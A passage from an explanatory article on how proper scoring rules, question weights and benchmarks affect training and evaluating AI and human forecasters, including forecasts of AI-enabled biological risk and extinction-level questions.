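Suppose the model answers the biology question four times, with forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Each forecast's advantage is the group's average Brier score minus its own, and training makes forecasts with a positive advantage more likely.

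| Forecast | Advantage after a Yes | Advantage after a No | Average if 60% of such questions resolve Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.02 |

After a single Yes, training favors 80%. Over many similar questions, it favors 60%, which is the right probability.

A fixed question weight of 10 would multiply every advantage by 10. The correct forecast would still have the highest average score, and the question would change the model more. But heavy weights make training noisier, just as they make rankings noisier. If developers update the model after every 32 questions, and one question has a weight of 100 while the rest have a weight of 1, the effective number of questions in that update is about 1.7.

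Weights also can't make up for missing examples. If a hundred training questions each ask about an event with a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. Training would then favor the lowest available forecast on every question, and larger weights would only strengthen this effect.

### Five proper scores, one model

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of proper score matters in training. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, changing only the score. They trained on 7,076 questions drawn from news between July 2024 and January 2026, and kept another 965 for testing. About 27% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes.

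The five scores were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two from the beta family. The spherical score is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(x² + (1 − x)²), where x is the forecast. Beta(8,8) gives the most weight to decision thresholds near 50%, and Beta(2,8) gives the most to low ones.

Beta(2,8) puts 22% of its weight on thresholds between 1% and 10%, compared with 9% for the Brier score. That would suit the developer who might add safeguards in that range. But it puts only about 0.3% of its weight below 1%, compared with 1% for the Brier score, so it does little to separate a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

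Each model answered every test question five times. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, after sorting forecasts into ten bins. The last column is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen Yes question than to a randomly chosen No question. Lower is better in every column except the last.

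| Score used in training | Brier score | Log score | Beta(2,8) score | Calibration error | Yes ranked above No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0993 | 0.0434 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0996 | 0.0568 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.1017 | 0.0538 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.1003 | 0.0449 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.1093 | 0.0954 | 73.7% |
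| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1067 | 0.1099 | 72.5% |

For comparison, forecasting 28.5% on every test question would give a Brier score of 0.204. All five trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained one.

Training on a weighted score didn't reliably produce the best model on that score. The Beta(2,8) model came third on its own measure, behind the log and Brier models. It came first when Turtel and colleagues used only one answer per question, so the order is probably due to chance. The Beta(8,8) model was the worst of the five on its own measure however they evaluated it. This may be because the Beta(8,8) score hardly changes between forecasts of 5% and 10%, so it provided little training signal on the many questions where low forecasts were appropriate.

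Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to split each improvement in the Brier score into parts due to changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is how closely the forecasts track what will happen, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, and positive numbers are improvements.

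| Score used in training | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reducing bias accounted for more than half of the estimated net improvement in all five models. After training, the models gave low probabilities more often, which suited questions whose answers were mostly No. This gain may not carry over to questions with a different share of Yes answers, and Turtel and colleagues warn that Beta(2,8) may be especially sensitive to that share.

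The split can matter when choosing a model. An official who acts on a single forecast would want little noise, which favors the log model. If she can run a model several times and take the median, some of the noise cancels out. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

The experiment's main weakness is that Turtel and colleagues trained each of the five models only once. When they repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the order reversed, with the log models averaging a Brier score of 0.1651 and the Brier models 0.1662. The three Brier models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider gap than the one between the top four rewards in the main comparison, so the order of those four means very little. The difference in the kind of error was more consistent, as the Brier models again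 gained more information and the log models again had less bias and noise.

The experiment also used only one starting model and one set of training settings, which may have suited some scores better than others. Turtel and colleagues limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the experiment can't show how well any of the scores would work for risks below 0.1%.

### How dividing by the spread changes the weights

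Standard group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Turtel and colleagues deliberately left out the division. Dividing keeps the adjustments similar in size across questions, but it also undoes question weights. If the organiser multiplies every score on the attack question by 10, the standard deviation also becomes 10 times as large, so the division cancels the weight.

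Multiplying by the weight after the division would bring it back. But the division also creates an outcome-dependent weight, which is harder to notice.

Suppose the model's forecasts for a question are bunched closely around x, with a standard deviation of s. Take one forecast that is higher than the average by a small amount d. Under the Brier score, its advantage before the division is about 2(1 − x)d after a Yes and −2xd after a No. The standard deviation of the group's scores is about 2(1 − x)s after a Yes and 2xs after a No. Dividing gives

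- after a Yes: 2(1 − x)d / 2(1 − x)s = d/s
- after a No: −2xd / 2xs = −d/s.

If the real probability is p, the average advantage is

p(d/s) − (1 − p)(d/s) = (2p − 1)d/s.

The average advantage no longer depends on the current forecast, x. If p is below one half, a higher forecast always has a negative average advantage, so training keeps pushing the forecasts down, even when they are already far too low. If p is above one half, training keeps pushing them up. Absolute error creates the same incentive, so the strictly proper score has become improper. The log score gives the same result, because dividing by the spread removes the difference in slope between the two rules.

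In the distortion formula, the division multiplies the penalty after a Yes by x/(1 − x) relative to the penalty after a No. For an event with a 30% chance, a model that already forecasts 30% would score best by moving to 15.5%. That move changes the weights, and the model would then score best by forecasting 7.3%. For an attack with a 1% chance, the first step alone would take the forecast from 1% to about 0.01%. Training a model on rare disasters with this method would therefore teach it to give them probabilities that are far too low.

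Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in experiments. They first created 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a Yes, and used the log score to train a very simple model to choose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. After training with standard GRPO, the model chose 1% for every category with a chance below one half and 99% for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

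They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene in real biology experiments would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in other genes. The calibration error was 0.292 when training divided by the spread and 0.036 when it didn't. Two other training methods that don't divide by the spread also produced well-calibrated models.

A developer could easily miss the problem by checking only accuracy, meaning how often the model's forecast is on the right side of 50%. In the biology experiment, accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without it.

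The formula above assumes closely bunched forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the division does little harm while the forecasts are spread evenly over the whole scale, because the scores then vary about as much after a Yes as after a No. The bias appears as the forecasts converge. They calculated a similar pattern for the Brier score but didn't train a model on it. Their biology data contained equal numbers of Yes and No answers by design, so the experiment didn't test rare events directly.

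### How benchmarks weight their questions

Developers also compare finished systems on public benchmarks, which use their own weights. ForecastBench gives half of its overall score to questions from databases and half to questions from forecasting platforms, and it adjusts for difficulty. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code, the main leaderboard adjusts scores on platform questions by taking a system's Brier score and subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due.

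Suppose the market price implies a 5% chance of an event and a system says 10%. If the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.81 − 0.9025 = −0.0925, and otherwise it is 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. The market's score depends on the outcome, but the system's forecast can't change it, so subtracting the market's score keeps the adjusted score proper. Dividing by the market's score would make it improper, because a No would count 361 times as much as a Yes and a system would do best by forecasting almost zero.

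Giving platform questions and database questions half of the overall score each also creates large weights. The superforecasters on ForecastBench have 57 resolved platform questions and 521 resolved database questions, so each platform question counts about nine times as much as each database question. This ratio comes from how many questions of each kind happened to resolve.

Prophet Arena is a benchmark built on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events containing 72,136 yes-or-no questions. An event such as a basketball championship can include one question for every team, so the benchmark averages the Brier score within each event first and then across events. Each question in a 30-team event therefore has a weight of 1/30 in that event's score. Like Metaculus' weights for overlapping questions,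 this method is meant to stop one event from dominating.

The benchmark also measures how much money a system would make by betting $1 on every question. The system buys Yes if its probability is above the market price and No otherwise. If the price implies 1%, a correct bet on Yes pays $100 and a correct bet on No pays about $1.01. Any forecast above 1% leads to the same bet on Yes. This is the V-shaped rule that Li and colleagues found best for motivating research, multiplied by 100, with the market price in place of the prior.

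Betting $1 on every question also puts far more weight on long shots. If a system bets on the wrong side of the price q, its expected loss is the gap between the real probability and q, divided by q(1 − q). For the same gap, the expected loss is about 25 times as large at a price of 1% as at 50%.

The two measures can rank systems differently even on a single question. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a 60% chance of happening and the market price is 50%. One system forecasts 45% and another forecasts 90%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33, but it bets on No because its forecast is below the market price, and its expected return is 80 cents per dollar bet. The second bets on Yes, with an expected return of $1.20 per dollar.

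Real systems also ranked differently on the Brier score and on returns. In results up to October 2025, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best Brier score but came sixth on returns. Claude Opus 4.1 was tenth on the Brier score and first on returns, and GPT-4o was sixteenth and second. Developers have since replaced these models. None of the systems broke even, and much of the difference in rankings could be luck, since a few winning bets on unlikely outcomes can decide the returns.

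About 76% of the events were about sports. Yang and colleagues checked whether this mattered by taking a smaller sample with equal shares of sports, entertainment, politics and everything else. The five models they compared still ranked in the same order by Brier score.

FutureX, another live benchmark, sorts questions into four tiers of difficulty. The results listed in Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* are consistent with weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with the hardest tier counting most. The leading system, Milkyway, scored 60.9 overall and the runner-up, MiroFlow, scored 57.5 (higher is better). Equal weights would have widened Milkyway's lead from 3.4 points to 4.8, while counting only the hardest tier would have put MiroFlow first.

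According to Yang and colleagues, FutureX requires a definite answer rather than a probability. Its weights are fixed, but no weight can show whether a system that answers No estimates the risk at 3% or 40%.

In its FutureEval tournaments for AI systems, Metaculus ranks by total rather than average peer score, so answering more questions helps a good system. In spring 2026, one system's average would have placed it in the top five, but it finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

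None of these weights depends on how much harm an event would cause. Difficulty is a poor substitute for harm, because a hard question about a basketball game can get more weight than an easier one about a pandemic.

### AI systems against professional forecasters

FutureEval also compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the latest results, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The table gives the AI team's average score against the professionals, and a negative number means the professionals did better.

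| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 61% to the outcome that happened scores 20 points more than one who gives it 50%. A forecaster who gives it 50.13% scores only 0.26 points more than one who gives it 50%.

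The best individual people still have a small lead. In summer 2026, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The choice of AI systems also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

An average score doesn't show how often each team did better or by how much. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but Metaculus found that many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. Weighting the questions by importance could therefore have clearly shifted the result toward either team, depending on which questions got more weight.

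Results elsewhere are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically tied with the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above them on platform questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August in that summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

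The ForecastBench comparison is less direct than the one on Metaculus because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the AI systems have mostly answered different ones since. The difficulty adjustment is meant to account for this difference. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed, because the index also reflects the average difficulty of all the questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

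In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity and says AI systems haven't matched its superforecasters in client work, although it admits the sample is small. It also points out that Metaculus' tournament questions are all short-term, which limits what they show about longer forecasts.

### Do ordinary questions test forecasts of rare disasters?

Good results on ordinary questions show that a system can find relevant news, estimate how often similar things happen and avoid obvious overconfidence. These skills should help with forecasts of rare disasters, but an average score can't show whether the system gets small probabilities right.

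Suppose an attack has a 3% chance of happening. The professionals forecast 3%, and an AI system forecasts 0.1%. An official who takes precautions when the risk is at least 2% would take them based on the professionals' forecast but not the system's. Yet if no attack happens, which is 97% likely, the system outscores the professionals by 2.9 points. If an attack does happen, it scores 340 points lower than they do. On average, it scores about 7.3 points lower.

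If this were one of 99 equally weighted questions, the error would change the expected average by 0.07 points. The 95% confidence interval for the spring 2026 comparison extended 3.6 points in each direction, so the comparison would not reveal the error, even though it reversed the official's decision. Calibration error based on ten bins could also miss the error, because forecasts of 0.1% and 3% fall into the same bin.

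AI systems also get help on platform questions that they may not have when forecasting a new kind of disaster. ForecastBench shows them a recent market price. When Dominus compared runs of the benchmark's own models, the median index was 68.1 with that price and 51.5 without it. Always saying 50% scores 50, and copying the price would have scored about 70.9. A question about the first mass-casualty attack using AI may have no well-informed market price.

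A benchmark could test small probabilities directly if it had enough low-probability questions. It would need about 250 independent questions like the attack question, each with a real chance of 3%, for the gap in average score between forecasts of 3% and 0.1% to reach twice its standard error. ForecastBench may already have enough, since about half of its platform questions have a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. But many of those questions are close to settled, and recognizing that an event has almost run out of time to happen is a different skill from estimating the chance of something that has never happened before.

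## How have forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities been scored so far?

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Forecasters can predict a model's result on a test of such a capability, the risk level its developer will declare, or the harm people will suffer. Harm matters most, but organisers have mostly scored forecasts of test results and declared risk levels, because those questions resolve sooner.

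The Virology Capabilities Test is a typical test. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. A forecasting question about a new model's score is easy to settle because testers can run the model on the test and publish the result, but a high score does not cause harm by itself.

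A declared risk level matters more because it can commit the developer to stronger safeguards. But it also depends on the developer's rules and judgement, so a forecaster can judge a model correctly and still mispredict the level its developer will declare. AI Digest's survey about 2025 asked about four of OpenAI's risk categories, but the question on persuasion went unresolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents overrated OpenAI's incentive to underreport growing risks.

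Questions about harm have the highest stakes and the fewest Yes answers to learn from. Even a Yes answer may not show what AI contributed. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asks about "human-caused" outbreaks, which include laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, with or without AI.

### A test passed early and a trial that disappointed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the study behind the 0.3% and 1.5% epidemic risks mentioned earlier. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 and 13 scenarios for what AI might be able to do. The 1.5% figure applied if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the virology test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a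 biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched that team by April 2025.

Someone whose median date is after 2030 gives at most a 50% chance of arrival by the end of any year up to 2030. Under the ranked probability score, her penalty is at least 0.25 on each of the six year-end questions from 2025 to 2030, or at least 1.5 in total.

Nobody can yet score the epidemic forecasts, and one result at the end of 2028 won't do much to show which was more accurate. If 1.5% is the right probability, it would take about a thousand independent years like 2028 for its average log score to beat that of 0.3% by twice the standard error. The important question in this study had no score, so the easy questions didn't outweigh it.

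Passing the virology test was also a poor guide to how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several language models from summer 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

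In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted.

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

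The biosecurity experts ranked between the other two groups. The samples were small, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the order held in over 75% of resampled data sets.

Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and then overestimated how much it would help novices with laboratory work. The first question favours people who expect rapid progress and the second favours sceptics, so an organiser who weights one heavily is partly choosing which group will look better.

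Parry and colleagues ranked respondents on 12 questions with known answers, using a score for forecasts stated as percentiles. For a 75th percentile forecast, a typical score of this kind penalizes each point of error three times as heavily when the result is above the forecast as when it is below. This is another lopsided penalty that encourages honesty, because forecasters minimize their expected penalty by giving the number they believe the result has a 75% chance of falling below.

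The 12 scored questions couldn't include the one about a major outbreak in 2028. The 15 most accurate respondents put the probability of that outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. The gap is small given that the middle half of all answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, so accuracy on the scored questions was little help in deciding whom to believe on the unscored one. After 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

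### Four AI questions out of 38

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The 38 questions cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI progress.

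Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But on four questions about AI progress, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, while superforecasters gave only 9.7%. Because these were only four of the 38 questions, the experts' clear lead on AI barely affects the overall comparison.

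Forecasters could do well on many of the other questions without much insight. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. These easy questions outweighed the more informative ones in the scores. Giving more weight to every question about a catastrophe wouldn't have fixed that, since someone who always says "almost zero" also scores well on catastrophes that don't happen.

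The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) left out some of the most important questions, so they had no weight in its scoring. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the institute asked about catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens in a separate survey because it was concerned about information hazards, which are facts or ideas that could help someone do harm.

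Interim rankings give no weight to questions that are still unanswered. After three years, the tournament had answers to 22% of its questions, and the next large batch is due in 2030. Its early results also don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust, because accuracy on the 38 answered questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on risks by 2100. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that an earlier set of 111 AI questions had 69 clear answers by June 2023.

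### Surveys about the coming year

AI Digest's survey avoids the long wait by asking about the end of the following year. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and respondents could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Five of its 11 questions were about tests, four about OpenAI's risk levels, one about revenue and one about public concern. Ten of the questions resolved, and if they count equally, the only one about weapons capable of mass casualties gets a tenth of the total weight.

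The median respondent did well on most of the tests. On FrontierMath, for example, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. That forecast and the 30% forecast for OpenAI's weapons category were both clear misses on questions closely related to misuse, so weighting questions by importance would have made the median respondent look worse.

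On the three OpenAI questions that resolved, the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for the weapons category and 65% for model autonomy. All three resolved Yes, which gives an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on each. With a weight of 10 on the weapons question and 1 on the others, the average would be 0.432.

The survey ranked 413 people. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland explains that he kept his own entry anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. The post also gives separate ranks for the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and the 275 who answered after. The announcement raised the highest known FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which made the FrontierMath question much easier for later respondents.

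Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, came third overall even though she expected AI companies' annualized revenue to be $17 billion and it reached about $30.5 billion. Her forecasts for 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, show that rare dangers have little effect on an ordinary score. She made ten predictions about tasks AI would or wouldn't be able to do, with about 80% confidence in each. She also gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research, 5% to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every domain, 2.5% to AI that could survive without humans, and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control.

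If she is well calibrated, she should expect a Brier score of 0.16 on each of the ten task predictions. If none of the four extreme outcomes happens, their scores will total 0.013, less than a tenth of the expected score for a single task prediction, such as whether AI can organise a wedding. In that case, forecasting 0% for loss of control instead of 0.5% would lower her total by 0.000025. She checked the ten task predictions five months early in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), but the four extreme ones stay open until the end of December.

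The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a continuing survey, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly record of what experts, superforecasters and the public believe about AI. The fourth wave covered AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the building of data centres, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Scoring that wave with equal weights would count a question about a company's valuation as much as one about the automation of AI research.

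Even a proper score on one of the panel's most prominent questions would test only how well people predict the panel's votes, not how well they forecast AI progress. The question asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. The institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) pointed out this mistake, and the institute corrected its report. Someone who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance and that everyone would then recognise it would answer 23%, but so would someone who was certain progress would be moderate and expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

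### How a weight of ten changes the winner

The new calculation below uses the institute's published group figures for the tournament and the laboratory trial to show how importance weights would affect a real comparison. It treats the four AI results in the tournament as events that happened and scores the probabilities that experts and superforecasters gave them. For the trial, it treats a forecast that 40% of novices with AI would succeed as a 40% chance of success for each novice, then averages the Brier score over the group. This puts all five questions on the same scale.

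| Question | Experts' forecast | Superforecasters' forecast | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.618 | 0.823 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% | 0.563 | 0.861 |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.319 | 0.638 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.835 | 0.955 |
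| Novices with AI in the laboratory trial | 40% | 16.2% | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| Average, equal weights | | | 0.501 | 0.668 |
| Average, weight of 10 on the trial | | | 0.288 | 0.278 |

The experts win easily when the questions have equal weights, but the superforecasters win narrowly when the trial has a weight of 10. The order changes at a weight of about 8.6, which isn't extreme for a question about biological misuse compared with a reading test. The four tournament questions are also related, since fast progress in AI made all of them more likely to resolve as they did. If Metaculus' formula for related questions reduced their weights, a weight of about 4 on the trial would be enough to change the order.

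The same five results can support both "experts beat superforecasters on AI" and "superforecasters beat experts on AI", depending on how they are weighted. They don't show that superforecasters are better judges of biological risk, because the two studies had different participants, the tournament's experts mostly weren't asked about the trial, and anyone choosing weights now already knows the answers.

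### Do developers act on forecasts?

AI developers' frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities rely mainly on tests. According to *AI and biological risk*, an overview of Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluations, an Anthropic model that reaches the CBRN-3 capability threshold has to meet the company's third level of safety measures, and one that reaches CBRN-4 has to meet the fourth. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Both companies check for biological capabilities with benchmarks, attempts by testers to get dangerous help, and simulated trials.

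OpenAI's 2023 framework listed forecasting among its purposes, alongside tracking, evaluating and protecting against catastrophic risks. But its "High" threshold for these weapons describes what a model enables people to do. It doesn't include a probability of an attack, or specify how likely a model must be to reach "High" before the company would start to prepare. A forecaster therefore can't take a decision threshold from the framework and build a score around it.

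The epidemic study gives some idea of what such a threshold might be. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models into giving dangerous help and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The difference of 0.85 percentage points, multiplied by 100,000 deaths, is 850 expected deaths a year.

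If the capability has a probability p of existing next year, and the safeguards do no good without it, they would prevent 850p expected deaths. Someone who thinks the safeguards are worth adopting to prevent 85 expected deaths should want them in place once p reaches 10%, and someone who would adopt them to prevent 8.5 should want them in place at 1%. These figures come from medians of rough judgements, and a developer can't pass the screening law by itself, but they suggest that waiting for a test to confirm the capability could mean acting too late.

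Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set concrete triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to estimate how an outcome would change under different policies, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether acting would make it less likely. Both ideas suit weighted scoring, since a trigger agreed in advance helps identify which questions should get more weight.

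### A small question set for biological misuse

An organiser could combine questions that resolve soon with one about actual harm, as in the illustrative set below. The weights are judgements of importance, and the organiser announces them before anyone forecasts.

| Question | Weight | Example of an error | Added expected penalty, unweighted | Added expected penalty, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
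| By the end of 2027, will an AI system outscore the best of five expert teams on a new, unpublished test of laboratory troubleshooting? | 1 | Says 60%, should say 70% | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| By the end of 2027, will a leading developer report that a model has crossed the next biological threshold in its framework? | 2 | Says 30%, should say 40% | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| If researchers repeat the laboratory trial in 2027, will at least 25% of novices with AI complete all three core tasks? | 5 | Says 5%, should say 15% | 0.070 | 0.35 |
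| Will a human-caused outbreak that starts in 2028 kill at least 100,000 people within a year? | 20 | Says 0.3%, should say 1.5% | 0.012 | 0.24 |

The penalties use the log score. Under the Brier score, the error in the last row would add only 0.000144, compared with 0.01 for the error in the first row, so the outbreak question would need a weight of about 70 for the two errors to count equally. Forecasters should be able to enter probabilities as low as 0.001%, because a quarter of the respondents in the laboratory study put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less. The 0.1% minimum that many sites use would force forecasters with such low estimates to overstate the risk.

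The first question needs a new test because models have already passed the old one. For the second, the organiser should name the developers and use the wording of their frameworks on the day the question opens, so that the question still stands if a company drops a category. The third can be scored only if someone repeats the trial. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected a success rate of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, so 25% would be a surprise. They also said that a 25% success rate, with only 5% in the internet-only group, would raise their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. An official who plans to act on the trial could therefore split the last question into a conditional pair.

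With these weights, the set's effective number of questions is only 1.8. On the last question, a forecaster who said 0.3% will finish 0.24 points ahead of one who said 1.5% if there is no outbreak, and 32 points behind if there is one. The organiser should pay forecasters in proportion to their scores rather than give a prize to the winner, and publish the results for each question separately.

The organiser also has to decide what forecasters may discuss. None of the four questions asks how someone would cause an outbreak, but a forecaster might describe a method when explaining an unusually high probability. Similar questions were left out in 2022, but the organiser can include the outbreak question by keeping the written reasons private while still collecting and scoring the probabilities.

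## How can a forecast be scored if the worst outcome leaves no one to score it?

Human extinction would leave nobody to calculate or receive the scores. An organiser could still score a forecast about an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, because nearly everyone would survive it.

Suppose an organiser uses the Brier score and multiplies the penalty by w if humanity goes extinct. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and states x will never face that penalty, so her expected penalty is

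p × 0 + (1 − p)x² = (1 − p)x².

This is lowest at x = 0, whatever she believes. The weight w drops out because a penalty that nobody can apply is zero, however large the multiplier. She may still answer honestly because she wants to inform people, but the score gives her no reason to.

Questions that resolve far in the future pose a different problem. Suppose a question will resolve in 2100 and people will be around to see either answer. If a forecaster cares only a tenth as much about a score in 2100 as about one today, both possible penalties shrink to a tenth. She still does best by reporting honestly, but she has little reason to work hard. Sarma and colleagues point out that distant questions in prediction markets also tie up traders' money, and that wealthy traders can more easily manipulate the price when few others take part. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon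 Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an experiment that pays traders interest on the value of their positions. Interest can compensate traders for waiting, but it doesn't help when the outcome they bet on would leave no one to collect the payout.

An organiser could try collecting the extinction penalty in advance. A forecaster who states an extinction risk of x would pay (1 − x)² now and get 1 − 2x back if humanity survives to 2100. Her net cost would be (1 − x)² after extinction and x² after survival, which is the Brier score, so she would do best by stating the risk she believes. But this works only if she values the refund as much as money today. If she values it half as much, someone who believes the risk is 1% does best by stating 50.5%. The organiser couldn't tell whether a high forecast came from a belief that extinction is likely, from impatience, or from an expectation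 of dying of old age before the refund.

### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes using other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to try to be accurate does best by trying to be accurate too.

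A forecaster who is rewarded for matching other people's answers might expect them to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, with a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the careful modelling, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same number.

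In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to be scored against the outcomes, against a panel of superforecasters, or not at all. The table shows each group's median error (lower is better), measured in standard deviations relative to the unscored group's average.

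| How the organisers scored people | Central estimates | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Against the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Against the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, against the outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

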